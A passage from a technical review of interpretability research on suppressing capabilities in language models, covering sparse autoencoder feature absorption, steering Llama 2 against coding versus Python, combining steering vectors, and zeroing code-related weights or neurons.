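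The researchers then studied public SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small open language model, using families of nouns from WordNet. For each family, they measured how much better the SAE's directions matched the parent than the children. This difference should be larger for families with a lower estimated boundary, so the two should be negatively correlated.

| Families | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
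| 50 used to develop the measures | −0.681 | −0.933 |
| Held out (75 at layer 6, 41 at layer 11) | −0.605 | −0.914 |

The held-out results are good evidence of a real pattern, because the researchers fixed their measures before scoring those families, and groups of unrelated children did not show the pattern. They are weaker evidence for the formula itself. The researchers developed these measures after their preregistered one failed, with a correlation of +0.41 where they had required −0.6 or lower. They also estimated the boundary from the size of each family rather than the number of children active at once, and then controlled for family size. This leaves mostly the effect of α, so the result may only mean that SAEs favour the parent when its children are similar.

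An intervention at layer 6 tested suppression more directly. Adding the parent direction raised the score of the parent category, relative to others, by a median of 0.0523, while random directions had almost no effect. Ablating the parent direction lowered the score by 0.0086, about a sixth as much. Adding a child direction had the same effect as adding the parent direction, so the test could not distinguish the effect of the general concept from that of the specific ones.

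### Whether latents form hierarchies

The specific latents that absorb a general feature often fire on cases outside the general concept, although the account of absorption so far assumes they don't. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treated each latent as the set of tokens on which it fires and compared these sets across 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, again using the first-letter task. About half of an absorbing latent's tokens did not start with the letter. For 99.99% of absorbing latents, neither the latent's set nor the general latent's set contained the other.

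In one SAE, the main latent for S did not fire on 682 tokens that start with S. A latent for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them, but also on "estanding". Other absorbing latents represented a word together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". The general latents did not match their letters well either. A latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and the latent for S represented roughly "an s near the start".

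These overlaps complicate the simple explanation of absorption, in which the specific concept always implies the general one. They also make absorption harder to repair, because zeroing the "st" latent to cover tokens the S latent misses would disturb tokens that don't start with S.

Sparse autoencoder latents rarely reproduced human hierarchies. Zhang, Lin and colleagues matched each group of tokens, such as those starting with "st", to the smallest latent that fired on at least 70% of the group. Of 58,104 pairs in which one group contained the other, only 0.8% matched latents that were nested in the same way. In 39% of pairs, the specific and general groups matched the same latent, and in 29% they matched latents that were not nested. Days of the week had their own latents, but these often lay outside the latent for "time".

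The researchers got better results when they started from latents instead of concepts. They took a latent and looked for a somewhat broader one that covered most of its tokens. About 70% of these pairs made sense as a specific and a general concept, such as news organisations under news media. SAEs therefore contain some hierarchies, but not necessarily the one an operator is looking for.

As the average number of active latents per token increased, the probability that the parent latent was active when its child was active rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. By the time it reached 0.99, though, the latents were firing on several unrelated concepts. Loosening the sparsity penalty makes a general latent less likely to miss cases it should cover, but beyond some point it also makes the latent less specific.

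Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out seven requirements for a good hierarchy:

1. People can interpret each latent.
2. A child is more specific than its parent.
3. Children of the same parent resemble one another.
4. Whenever a child is active, its parent is active too.
5. The parent is usually at least as active as the child.
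6. An active parent usually comes with an active child.
7. The parent's activation rises with those of its children.

They tested six types of SAE on representations of images. In an ordinary SAE, about a third of the latents fitted into a hierarchy, and these did well on the second and third requirements. In one hierarchy, roosters, hens and eggs were under chickens, and chickens were under birds, although angels were also under birds. Most types of SAE produced hierarchies with only two levels.

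The ordinary SAE did worse on the requirements about activation. The researchers had linked two latents only if the parent was nearly always active when the child was, which excluded most cases of ordinary absorption. They still found a milder version, which they call soft absorption, where both latents are active but the parent weakens as the child strengthens. On average, parent and child activations rose together, but every type of SAE had many families in which they moved in opposite directions. Zeroing the parent latent in such a family would remove the least activation in the clearest examples of the child.

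One of the six designs builds a hierarchy into the SAE. Its parent and child features were active together as intended, but many children had no clear meaning, and they were usually less specific than their parents. All these results come from images, so they may not carry over to text.

### Protecting the general latents

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs to keep general latents intact. A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested SAEs of increasing size. The smallest uses only the first latents in the list, and each larger one uses those of the previous one plus some more. During training, each SAE must reconstruct the activation by itself, and the loss adds up their errors.

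This removes much of the benefit of absorption. Suppose the smallest SAE contains the latent for "starts with S", and only a larger one contains the latent for "short". If the S latent stays inactive on "short", no other latent in the smallest SAE makes up for it, and that SAE's error rises. The S latent therefore has to fire on all words that start with S, and the "short" latent only needs to add what is specific to that word.

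In a simulation with a known hierarchy, an ordinary SAE's parent latent stayed inactive whenever one of its children was active, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered parents and children separately. Bussmann and colleagues also trained ordinary SAEs of several sizes on a small model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names including "Lily". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the general one no longer fired on that name. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary ones and were better at erasing chosen concepts, but their reconstruction was slightly worse.

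Matryoshka SAEs don't solve the problem completely. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, 10,880 of them arranged in hierarchies. They used F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, to score how accurately each latent detected its best-matching feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best of the five designs, at about 0.88, but simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974. Real activations are probably harder, since these artificial ones satisfied the linear representation hypothesis exactly.

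In Grandien and colleagues' tests, the nested design reduced ordinary absorption, but its latents were mostly abstract, with no clear step from general to specific. A variant that nests the number of active latents instead of the size of the SAE gave deeper and more meaningful hierarchies. Both designs remained prone to soft absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that retraining the SAE may not reproduce the same useful latents, so an operator could not count on finding the same coding latent again.

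### How much of its children's effects a parent covers

A general latent might not affect everything that its children affect, even if it has no gaps. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) measured this with a different method. Each transformer layer contains a block of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The method finds groups of neurons that are active together and treats each group as a feature. Applying the method again to those features merges them into broader ones, for example combining Python and JavaScript into programming.

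Each feature was amplified separately on 20 prompts to see which tokens became more likely. Coverage is the share of the children's ten most promoted tokens that also appear among the parent's 50 most promoted. It averaged 0.46 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.37 in Gemma 2 2B, against 0.05 and 0.00 for randomly chosen features. Parents therefore promote many of the same tokens as their children, but on average more than half of the children's top ten were missing from the parent's list.

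The measure may understate the overlap in large families. The children's lists shared almost no tokens, so ten children would promote about 100 different tokens, and a list of 50 could cover at most half of them. Many families also came from relations such as "a tire is part of a car", which differ from the relation between Python and coding.

The results for days of the week were clearer. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the neurons that all seven days shared raised the scores of all seven names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons unique to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. This is consistent with each day having a shared component and a specific one, as in linear nesting. But Shafran and colleagues only amplified features, and suppressing the shared neurons might not lower all seven scores by as much.

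### What absorption does to suppression

The invented example of three programming languages shows how absorption changes the effect of switching a latent off. In it, Python sits at p + q₁ and Java at p + q₂, where p is the shared coding vector and q₁ and q₂ are shorter vectors specific to each language. Suppose an SAE has a coding latent with direction p, but a Python latent with direction p + q₁ has absorbed the Python cases. Java has not been absorbed, so it activates both the coding latent and a Java latent with direction q₂.

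| Intervention | What is left of Python | What is left of Java |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the coding latent | p + q₁ (unchanged) | q₂ |
| Zero the Python latent | nothing | p + q₂ (unchanged) |
| Directional ablation along the coding latent | q₁ | q₂ |
| Directional ablation along the Python latent | nothing | 0.1p + q₂ − 0.9q₁ |

Zeroing the coding latent removes coding from Java but leaves Python untouched, whereas directional ablation along the same latent removes p from both languages. Zeroing can therefore understate a general feature's role. An experimenter who saw the model still write good Python after zeroing might wrongly conclude that coding is hard to suppress, or that the coding direction matters little. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes the related point about SAE tests that a latent's direction can match a feature exactly while the encoder fails to activate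 the latent when that feature is present.

Absorption can help suppress the narrow concept. Zeroing the Python latent removes everything about Python, including the component it shares with Java, but doesn't affect Java because the latent is inactive there. Directional ablation along the same latent would damage Java, because the latent's direction is the same as the Python vector made against prose, and ablating that vector damaged Java.

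The choice of intervention can therefore reverse which concept looks easier to suppress. Directional ablation makes the broad concept look easier to suppress when the shared component is large. Zeroing latents removes the narrow concept cleanly but the broad one only partly, because of absorption. However, the narrow removal is clean only if the Python latent fires only on Python, and the absorbing latents in Gemma-2-2B fired on many tokens that didn't start with their letter.

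An operator who wants to remove a broad concept can zero many latents at once. The method in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) is meant to make a model forget material about a chosen author. It ranks latents by how much more active they are on that material than on material to keep, then suppresses the top 50, 100, 200 or 500. This can include specific latents that have absorbed part of the target, but each additional latent may also fire on text that the operator didn't want to affect.

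## Steering against coding and against Python in Llama 2

Van der Weij and colleagues were the first to directly compare suppressing a broad skill with suppressing a narrower skill within it. They steered Llama 2 against coding and against Python, and measured how much steering against each one worsened the model's predictions on ordinary text.

### Why they expected coding to be harder

Earlier researchers had steered single behaviours or fairly narrow skills and reported little or no loss of general performance. Van der Weij and colleagues expected steering a broad skill to have less effect on that skill and to do more damage to general performance.

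They expected a smaller effect because the many skills within coding may not share a direction, and an activation pattern that is crucial for one skill could even harm another. For example, if a pattern helped the model write SQL but hindered it in JavaScript, removing the pattern would improve its JavaScript.

They expected more collateral damage, which they call the alignment tax, from steering against coding than against Python. This is because most changes to a model's activations make its predictions worse, and a broader target covers more of what the model writes. Coding probably also shares activations with other skills, so weakening it should weaken them too.

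### How the experiment worked

The experimenters used Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta. They took 5,000 samples each of ordinary text, code in general and Python. The text and general code came from the Pile, a large public collection of internet data, and the Python came from the CodeParrot dataset. They cut each sample to at most 4,096 tokens, the model's limit for a single input, and recorded the residual stream at the last token, the only position where the model can use the whole sample. Averaging the recordings for each type of sample gave three vectors, μ_text, μ_code and μ_Python.

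To steer against coding, they added the text average and subtracted the code average:

h ← h + α(μ_text − μ_code)

To steer against Python, they used μ_Python in place of μ_code.

Both interventions add the text average, μ_text, because activations typically sit at a consistent offset from zero, as *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) found. Subtracting μ_code alone would also subtract this offset, which has nothing to do with code. Adding μ_text restores the offset and makes each intervention a difference in means, with ordinary text as the contrast.

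For each layer, the experimenters tried coefficients from 0 up to 50, stopping early once accuracy on the target was close to zero. At each setting, they measured how often the model's top prediction for the next token was correct on 500,000 tokens of text and 500,000 tokens of code or Python. They divided each result by the unsteered model's accuracy, then plotted accuracy on the target against accuracy on text, which makes the comparison fair even if the two vectors differ in length.

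As a control, they repeated the experiment with shuffled vectors, which contain the same numbers in a different order. They say these change the activations by the same total amount as the real vectors. That is true of the combined vector only if the text and code averages were shuffled in the same way, which they do not specify. If the shuffles differed, the offset would no longer cancel, and the control would disturb the activations more than the real intervention does.

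The code and text samples also overlapped in content, because programs contain English comments and some of the text came from Stack Overflow, a programming forum where people post code. This overlap would make steering look somewhat less selective than it was.

### What happened to coding, Python and text

Steering reduced accuracy more on code than on text at most layers. At layer 15, about halfway through the model, a 10% loss on code came with a 3% loss on text. Stronger steering was less selective, reducing accuracy by 40% on code and 20% on text.

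The layer 15 result depended on the vector's direction. At the worse layers, the shuffled vectors did about as well as the real ones, so any disturbance of that size might have had the same effect.

The curves for Python looked much like the curves for coding, both over the whole range and at small losses of text accuracy. Neither prediction held, because coding was about as easy to suppress as Python and suppressing it reduced text accuracy by about as much. Van der Weij and colleagues base this on the similarity of plots from a single model, without a statistical test, so they could have missed a modest difference between the two skills.

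Steering against coding at layer 0 improved accuracy on code, the opposite of the intended result. Van der Weij and colleagues suggest that this could involve copy suppression, in which a later part of the model lowers the score of a token that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared in the text. If steering removed the early coding signal, this suppression might not occur. They call the idea speculative and did not test it.

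A vector from layer 0 may contain little information about coding. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, measured how well vectors from the last token of a text identify which mathematical concept the text is about. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the vectors scored 0.49 to 0.50 before the first layer and 0.65 to 0.67 after it. Scores levelled off at 0.72 or more about a quarter of the way through the model. A lack of information would explain a failure at layer 0, but not an improvement in coding.

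### Why the two results were so similar

Van der Weij and colleagues considered whether the two vectors simply distort the model by similar amounts. They thought this unlikely, because at layer 15 the Python activations were less spread out than those for general code. However, two vectors with the same direction but different lengths would trace the same curve, so the difference in spread does not rule out that the two interventions are nearly identical.

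Their other explanation is that Python made up a large part of the code in Llama 2's training data, which would make the two results highly correlated. They could not check this because the data is private. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reproduces a breakdown of the data by natural language, but it places code within a large "unknown" category and gives no figure for Python.

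Python's share of the 5,000 code samples matters too, because the code vector is an average over languages. If Python makes up a fraction f of those samples, then approximately

v_code = f·v_Python + (1 − f)·v_other

where each v is the average for that kind of code minus the average for text. Suppose that v_Python and v_other are equally long and at right angles. The cosine between v_code and v_Python is then 0.11 if Python makes up 10% of the samples, and 0.71 if it makes up half. If v_Python and v_other instead have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, the corresponding figures are 0.84 and 0.95. Python's share is therefore important only if programming languages have little in common relative to text.

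They probably do have a lot in common. In the earlier invented example, using prose as the contrast gave the coding and Python vectors a cosine of 0.97. Gangloff provides the best measurements of the effect in a real model, although for mathematics rather than code. Gangloff built vectors for 136 mathematical concepts, such as ring and metric space, and compared several choices of contrasting text in two reasoning models:

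| Contrasting text | Mean cosine between two concepts' vectors |
|---|---|
| History, biology, cooking, law and music | 0.80 to 0.82 |
| General mathematics | 0.73 to 0.75 |
| Average over all the mathematical concepts | about 0 |

The vectors made against non-mathematical text also had a mean cosine similarity of 0.71 to 0.74 with a general "mathematics" direction. With those vectors, a text about one concept scored nearly as high on an unrelated concept as on its own parent concept. If code behaves the same way, van der Weij and colleagues' Python vector was largely a coding vector, which would help explain why it worked as well as their coding vector.

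Van der Weij and colleagues did not report the cosine between their coding and Python vectors, which would be the most direct check. Their appendix shows only the distribution of activation values. This does not determine a vector's direction, because shuffling the values can change the direction without changing the distribution. Their released code includes stored activations from different runs, so it may be possible to calculate the cosine without repeating the experiment.

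The two tests were also scored similarly. Both counted only a loss of performance on text as a side effect, so any loss of performance on Java did not count against the Python vector.

A stricter test would build the Python vector by contrasting Python with other programming languages, then measure how much steering damages the model's performance in those languages. This would probably be harder. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering works better when the positive and negative examples are further apart in activation space, and Python should be closer to Java than to prose. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) deleted neurons to remove Python while keeping coding in general, and found the two less separable than code and general text.

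The choice between programming languages does seem to have a usable direction. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, computed the difference in mean activations between Python and C++ prompts in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When a programming problem named no language, the models nearly always chose Python. Adding the C++ direction switched many of their answers to C++, sometimes even when the prompt asked for Python. This is the same as subtracting the Python direction, so it suppresses Python while the model continues to write code.

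However, the effect varied between models, and was strongest in CodeGemma-7B and weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. Common choices such as Python were generally easier to induce than rarer ones. Rahman and colleagues measured only which language the model chose, not whether it could still write Python or whether the C++ programs worked.

### What next-token accuracy leaves out

Van der Weij and colleagues did not ask the steered model to write a program. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether a 20% drop in next-token accuracy on code, for example, would make a model with dangerous coding ability any safer.

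The drop could understate the harm to programming. In this kind of test, the model always sees the correct preceding tokens, even where it would have chosen a wrong one, so its mistakes do not accumulate as they do when it writes a program. If a program needs 100 correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each token right 99% of the time succeeds 37% of the time, and a model that gets each right 98% of the time succeeds 13% of the time.

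The drop could also overstate the loss of coding ability. Many different programs solve the same problem, and a model that prefers another variable name is marked wrong without losing any ability. Steering towards text may also just make the model predict English words where the code continues. A clear request for code might partly reverse that change in expression.

Llama 2 7B was weak at programming. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) reports that the base version solved 12.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, on its first attempt, and 20.8% of those in MBPP, a similar test. A more capable model might have more ways to write a working program, which would make its coding harder to suppress.

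First-attempt scores also understate what a persistent user could obtain. With 100 attempts per problem, the same model solved 44.4% of HumanEval and 65.5% of MBPP. A steering vector that made working programs rarer might not stop someone who could keep asking and test each answer.

There is indirect evidence that a vector against Python also affects other languages. Lucchetti and Guha, whose work Bau Lab summarises, used steering to correct models that predicted the wrong data type for a piece of code. Vectors made from Python examples also corrected errors in TypeScript, and vice versa. Those vectors targeted a task that both languages involve, so they do not show that a vector against Python itself would impair TypeScript. Van der Weij and colleagues suggest steering against languages other than Python as a next step, which would also help test whether Python's prominence in the training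 data matters.

### Suppressing several behaviours at once

An operator could also try to suppress a broad concept by using a separate vector for each part. The second half of van der Weij and colleagues' study is relevant, although they combined five tendencies rather than parts of one skill: myopia (preferring rewards now to larger ones later), wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and sycophancy about politics.

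For each behaviour, they had about 1,000 questions with two possible answers, one of which matched the behaviour. A myopia question, for example, offered an 8% chance of $100 today or a 12% chance of $200 in a month. They made each vector from 500 questions by subtracting the activations for the non-matching answer from those for the matching one. They chose coefficients using 200 more questions and tested on the rest. They rejected settings that made the model give invalid answers more than 5% of the time, or the same answer more than 95% of the time.

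At layer 15, four of the five vectors worked individually in both directions. The sycophancy vector had almost no effect.

Merging the five vectors into one mostly failed. The experimenters tried both the sum and the mean, with and without the coefficients that had worked for each vector individually, and they tried both adding and subtracting the result. Only myopia changed substantially in the intended direction, though one way of subtracting the merged vector made the model more myopic. Opposition to immigration generally changed in the wrong direction, wealth-seeking barely changed, and some combinations made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

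Geometry explains part of this. If five vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, their mean pushes only a fifth as far along each one as that vector would alone. Their sum pushes the full distance along each, but it is 2.2 times as long as any one of them, so it disturbs the model more. Averaging the vectors for different programming languages is less of a problem if they share a large component, as seems likely. The geometry does not explain why some behaviours moved the wrong way.

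Injecting the vectors at separate layers worked better. Van der Weij and colleagues injected the vector for myopia at layer 11, wealth-seeking at 12, sycophancy at 13, agreeableness at 14 and opposition to immigration at 15, and scaled all five by the same coefficient. Myopia and wealth-seeking changed about as much as they had when steered individually. The effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were smaller and less reliable, and sycophancy again did not change. Next-token accuracy on a mixture of text and code fell by only a couple of percentage points at coefficients of −1 and +1.

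The comparison somewhat favours separate layers, because the experimenters tried 81 values of the shared coefficient there but only a few fixed scalings of the merged vector. Later results are mixed. *SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) compared separate layers with an averaged vector on groups of three or four undesirable traits, using two ways of making the vectors. Separate layers gave stronger control in 11 of 14 comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 6 of 14 on Mistral 7B. The best layer for a trait also changed as the model generated text, and a method that reassigned layers at every token beat both alternatives in most cases.

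Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, found less reason to prefer separate layers. They combined vectors for writing styles in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With two styles, every method reduced the expression of each by an average of at least 15 points out of 100. Text steered at separate layers scored 41 and 48 out of 100 for coherence on the two models, while text steered with an average of equal-length vectors scored between 76 and 97, depending on the model and layer. With four styles, most methods produced little or none of the intended style.

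These studies mostly measured whether steering could induce traits, and none combined vectors for the parts of a single skill. Steering each part at a separate layer would also be hard to extend to a field with many parts, because Llama 2 7B has only 32 layers and van der Weij and colleagues' coding vector worked better at some layers than at others.

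## What programming languages share, and what removing coding removes with it

A model that can program in ten languages might have a general programming capability, plus a smaller component for each language that turns a solution into code in that language, or it might have ten mostly separate skills. Coding as a whole would be easier to suppress than Python alone in the first case, and harder in the second.

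Coding and Python gave similar results in Llama 2, possibly because they share a capability, but possibly because most of the code samples were in Python. A cleaner test would be to identify the coding capability using only other languages, remove it, and check whether the model can still write Python.

### Zeroing the weights that matter for code

In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three models by setting some of each model's weights to zero. Their results show how far different programming languages depend on the same weights. Because they didn't steer activations, their results don't show that a steering vector could have the same effect as zeroing weights.

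The experimenters began by estimating how much each weight matters for code. If L is the model's prediction loss and θ is a single weight, then θ · ∂L/∂θ is roughly how much the loss would change if that weight became zero. They added up the gradients over all the samples in one programming language, multiplied the total by the weight, took the absolute value, and then summed over the languages:

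I(θ) = Σ_d | θ · Σ_{x in d} ∂L(x)/∂θ |

Here d is a language and x is a sample of code in that language. A weight can score highly by mattering a lot for one language or moderately for many, so the score alone does not identify what the languages share.

Many weights that matter for code also matter for ordinary text. To protect these, Kum and colleagues calculated the same score on Wikipedia articles in six natural languages, and then selected

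R = top_k(I_code) \ top_k(I_text)

This is the set of weights that rank in the top fraction k for code but not for general text.

The code came from ten languages, none of them Python. The main test was HumanEval, whose 164 problems all ask for Python functions. The others were GSM8K, a set of school math word problems; HellaSwag, a test of common sense; and perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. As a control, the experimenters zeroed the same number of other weights in each weight matrix, with a similar spread of sizes.

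These are the results for k = 0.5%:

| Model | Weights zeroed | HumanEval (%) | GSM8K (%) | HellaSwag (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.29 |
| | Code region | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.25 |
| | Control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.43 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 6.26 |
| | Code region | 0.0 | 32.0 | 80.8 | 7.84 |
| | Control | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 | 6.57 |
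| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 13.28 |
| | Code region | 0.0 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 21.47 |
| | Control | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 14.94 |

All three models lost the ability to solve any HumanEval problem, although no Python was used to choose the weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, the region contained about 23.7 million weights, or 0.3% of the model, which is below the 0.5% cut-off because some of the top weights for code also ranked highly for text.

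This is strong evidence that Python depends on weights that other languages also use, but weaker evidence that the languages share most of what they need. A program fails if any necessary part is wrong, so losing one small shared component, such as the handling of brackets, could bring the score to zero. Kum and colleagues tested only Python, so we don't know how large the loss was in the ten languages they used for selection, though it was presumably large.

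### Why mathematics suffered

The damage to mathematics varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.5 points lower on GSM8K with the code region zeroed than with the control weights zeroed. The gap was only 7 points in Mistral 7B and 8 points in Llama 3.2 3B. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions, small enough for chance to produce a gap of 7 or 8 points. However, zeroing the code region did more damage than zeroing the control weights at every cut-off in both models, so the effect was probably real, though much smaller than in Llama 3.1 8B.

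Removing the last of the coding ability did disproportionate damage to mathematics. At a cut-off of 0.25%, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 3.7 on HumanEval, and its GSM8K score had fallen 34 points to 47.5. Raising the cut-off to 0.5% removed the remaining 3.7 points on HumanEval and another 29.5 on GSM8K. An operator who could tolerate an occasional working program would therefore keep more of the model's mathematics. These are single runs, though, and the trend was not smooth, since the GSM8K score was lower at 0.1% than at 0.25%.

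Kum and colleagues describe the region as biased towards code rather than exclusive to it. This is likely because their selection rule protects only weights that matter for Wikipedia articles, which contain little step-by-step calculation. The rule therefore did not protect weights that code shares with mathematics. Adding worked mathematics problems to the Wikipedia text might reduce the damage, but they did not try this.

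Other evidence suggests that training on code helps models with mathematics. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports 3,331 fine-tuning runs on code in ten programming languages, some of it deliberately corrupted. Disrupting the code's structure made the trained models worse, especially at mathematics and coding. Lower-level languages, which are closer to machine instructions, helped more with mathematics. These experiments measure the effects of training on code, so they do not show which weights coding and mathematics share.

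*Exploring Coding Spot*, an earlier study by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), shows how much it matters to protect the weights that are important for general text. It used a similar importance score and also left out Python, but did not exclude those weights. Zeroing 0.0025% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B cut its HumanEval score by 79%. It also cut GSM8K from 76.7 to 2.4, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.0 to 42.3. At 0.09%, HumanEval fell to zero, while MMLU and HellaSwag fell to 23.6 and 26.8, about what a model would score by guessing among four answers.

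These scores contradict Kim and colleagues' conclusion that intervening on the region largely spares other abilities. The weights most important for code are evidently important for nearly everything else, and an intervention designed without accounting for this will destroy the model along with its coding ability.

### Whether the region survives changes to the model

Operators often compress a model or train it further before deploying it. Kum and colleagues tested whether a region found beforehand would still work across 21 combinations of model and change. Some changes stored the weights at lower precision, and others removed 30% of them. To test further training, they found the region in a fully fine-tuned copy and zeroed it in a copy trained with LoRA, which learns a compact set of changes to the weights.

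Zeroing the old region reduced the HumanEval score to zero or nearly zero in every combination. Yet when the experimenters repeated the selection on the changed model, it chose a median of only about 60% of the old weights. Repeating the selection on an unchanged model with different samples chose at least 92.7% of the same weights.

Zeroing only the weights that appeared in both selections damaged coding more than zeroing either group of unshared weights in 20 of the 21 combinations, but it reduced the HumanEval score to zero in only four. Different selections can disable coding, so it doesn't depend on one small, fixed set of weights. The experiments don't show how easily someone could restore the skill by training the damaged model on code.

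### Deleting neurons instead of weights

Pochinkov and Schoots had earlier removed coding by deleting whole neurons, each of which has many weights. They measured each neuron's average absolute activation on text to forget and on text to keep, and calculated

score = importance(forget) / (importance(keep) + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. They deleted the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores, and repeated. Recalculating helps because other neurons sometimes take over the work of deleted ones.

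When neurons were deleted from OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, a 35% loss of next-token accuracy on code came with a 5% loss on general text, and an 80% loss on code came with a 20% loss on text. Steering Llama 2 with the coding vector also caused a 20% loss on text, but only a 40% loss on code. The models differ, so this doesn't establish that deleting neurons is better than steering, but it suggests that results from a single steering vector may understate how separable coding is from ordinary text.

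Perplexity on code rose 64-fold when perplexity on general text doubled. The general text still contained some code, even though Pochinkov and Schoots had filtered out anything labelled as coming from GitHub, so these figures may slightly understate how separable coding is.

Python was harder to separate from other code. The scoring rule helps explain why. A neuron that is equally active on Python and Java has a ratio near 1, so it ranks below any neuron that is more active on Python. If few neurons are much more active on Python, the method soon has to delete ones also used for other languages. Part of the difficulty came from the test itself. The general code that the method was supposed to preserve included Python, so removing Python would lower the score on that code.

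Python is probably hard to remove because it is similar to the code that the model must keep, rather than because it covers few skills. The same method easily separated bird recognition from other recognition in an image classifier, even though birds are also a narrow target.

Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether removing coding deletes the model's knowledge of programming principles or only its ability to handle text laid out as code. The same uncertainty applies to the zeroed weights, since HumanEval requires both the knowledge and the ability. Asking the damaged models to explain an algorithm in English, or to find the flaw in one, would help distinguish the two possibilities.

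### Steering between languages and libraries

Steering can also target a model's choice of language or library, rather than programming itself. Rahman and colleagues, whose C++ vector switched many answers away from Python, also steered between four pairs of libraries, which are collections of ready-made code:

- PyTorch and TensorFlow, for machine learning
- NumPy and CuPy, for numerical calculation
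- Matplotlib and Seaborn, for charts
- STL and Boost, for general programming in C++

They chose the best layer using half of the prompts and tested on the rest. Another language model judged which option each answer used.

All three models had strong preferences when the prompt named neither option, and adding a vector shifted those preferences substantially. As with languages, common libraries such as NumPy were generally easier to induce than rare ones such as CuPy and Boost. Steering towards Python, PyTorch, TensorFlow, STL or NumPy could often override a prompt that explicitly asked for the opposite option, but steering towards Boost, Seaborn or CuPy was less reliable. Steering too strongly between Matplotlib and Seaborn made the answers repetitive or incomplete.

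Because of this asymmetry, the options that are easiest to induce with these vectors are the hardest to suppress with them. Steering away from NumPy, for example, means steering towards CuPy, which is the harder direction. These easily induced options are also the ones a model is most likely to use.

Even complete success would show only a change in expression, because an answer in C++ doesn't show whether the model could have written it in Python. To test that, an experimenter would have to remove the choice of language, for example by asking the steered model to complete a half-written Python function or fix a bug in existing Python code. If steering didn't change the model's accuracy on these tasks, the vector would have suppressed its preference for Python but not its ability to write it.

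The conflicting prompts come closest to this, because some asked for Python while the vector steered towards C++. But an answer in broken Python would still have counted as Python, so the results can't distinguish a model that resisted the steering from one that had partly lost its ability to write Python.

### Separate components for the task and the language

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, tested more directly whether models represent a programming task separately from the language. They proposed that the internal state Z, after a model has read a request for a program, is approximately a sum:

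Z ≈ Z₀ + Z_F + Z_L + Z_S

Z₀ is common to all requests, Z_F represents what the program should compute, Z_L the language, and Z_S the strategy, either recursion (a function that calls itself) or iteration (a loop).

If this is right, the difference between "add the digits" and "multiply the digits" should be the same in every language. The experimenters measured such differences in several languages, averaged them, and added the average to the model's state for a request in a language they had left out. They then blocked the model's access to the original description, so it had to write the program from the edited state. They counted the program as a success if it passed six unit tests.

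They edited the keys and values that the model stores for each token and later uses in attention. This is similar to adding a steering vector, but it changes what the model has stored about the prompt rather than changing the residual stream directly.

In the Gemma and Qwen models tested, edits made from other programming languages usually worked nearly as well as edits made from the same language. When a request named neither a task nor a language, adding one edit for each could still produce a correct program. Adding a third edit for strategy was much less reliable. The edits did not work in Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code.

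Fine-tuning gave a similar result. After training on a single invented algorithm written only in Python, models could implement it in several other languages. Removing only the Python form of an algorithm would therefore probably leave the algorithm itself intact, so an operator would need to suppress it in every language.

The separation was not perfect, because the strategy component carried some information about its original language. When Christensen and colleagues took an iteration edit from Haskell, a language with an unusual style, and applied it to Java, the model wrote valid Java in a style closer to Haskell.

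These experiments also provide limited evidence about suppression. They installed or replaced components and never removed one without a substitute. The steering tests covered only four tasks, chosen because the models could already solve them without rereading the description. Python never received an edit, because the models would have produced it by default.

### Neurons for particular languages

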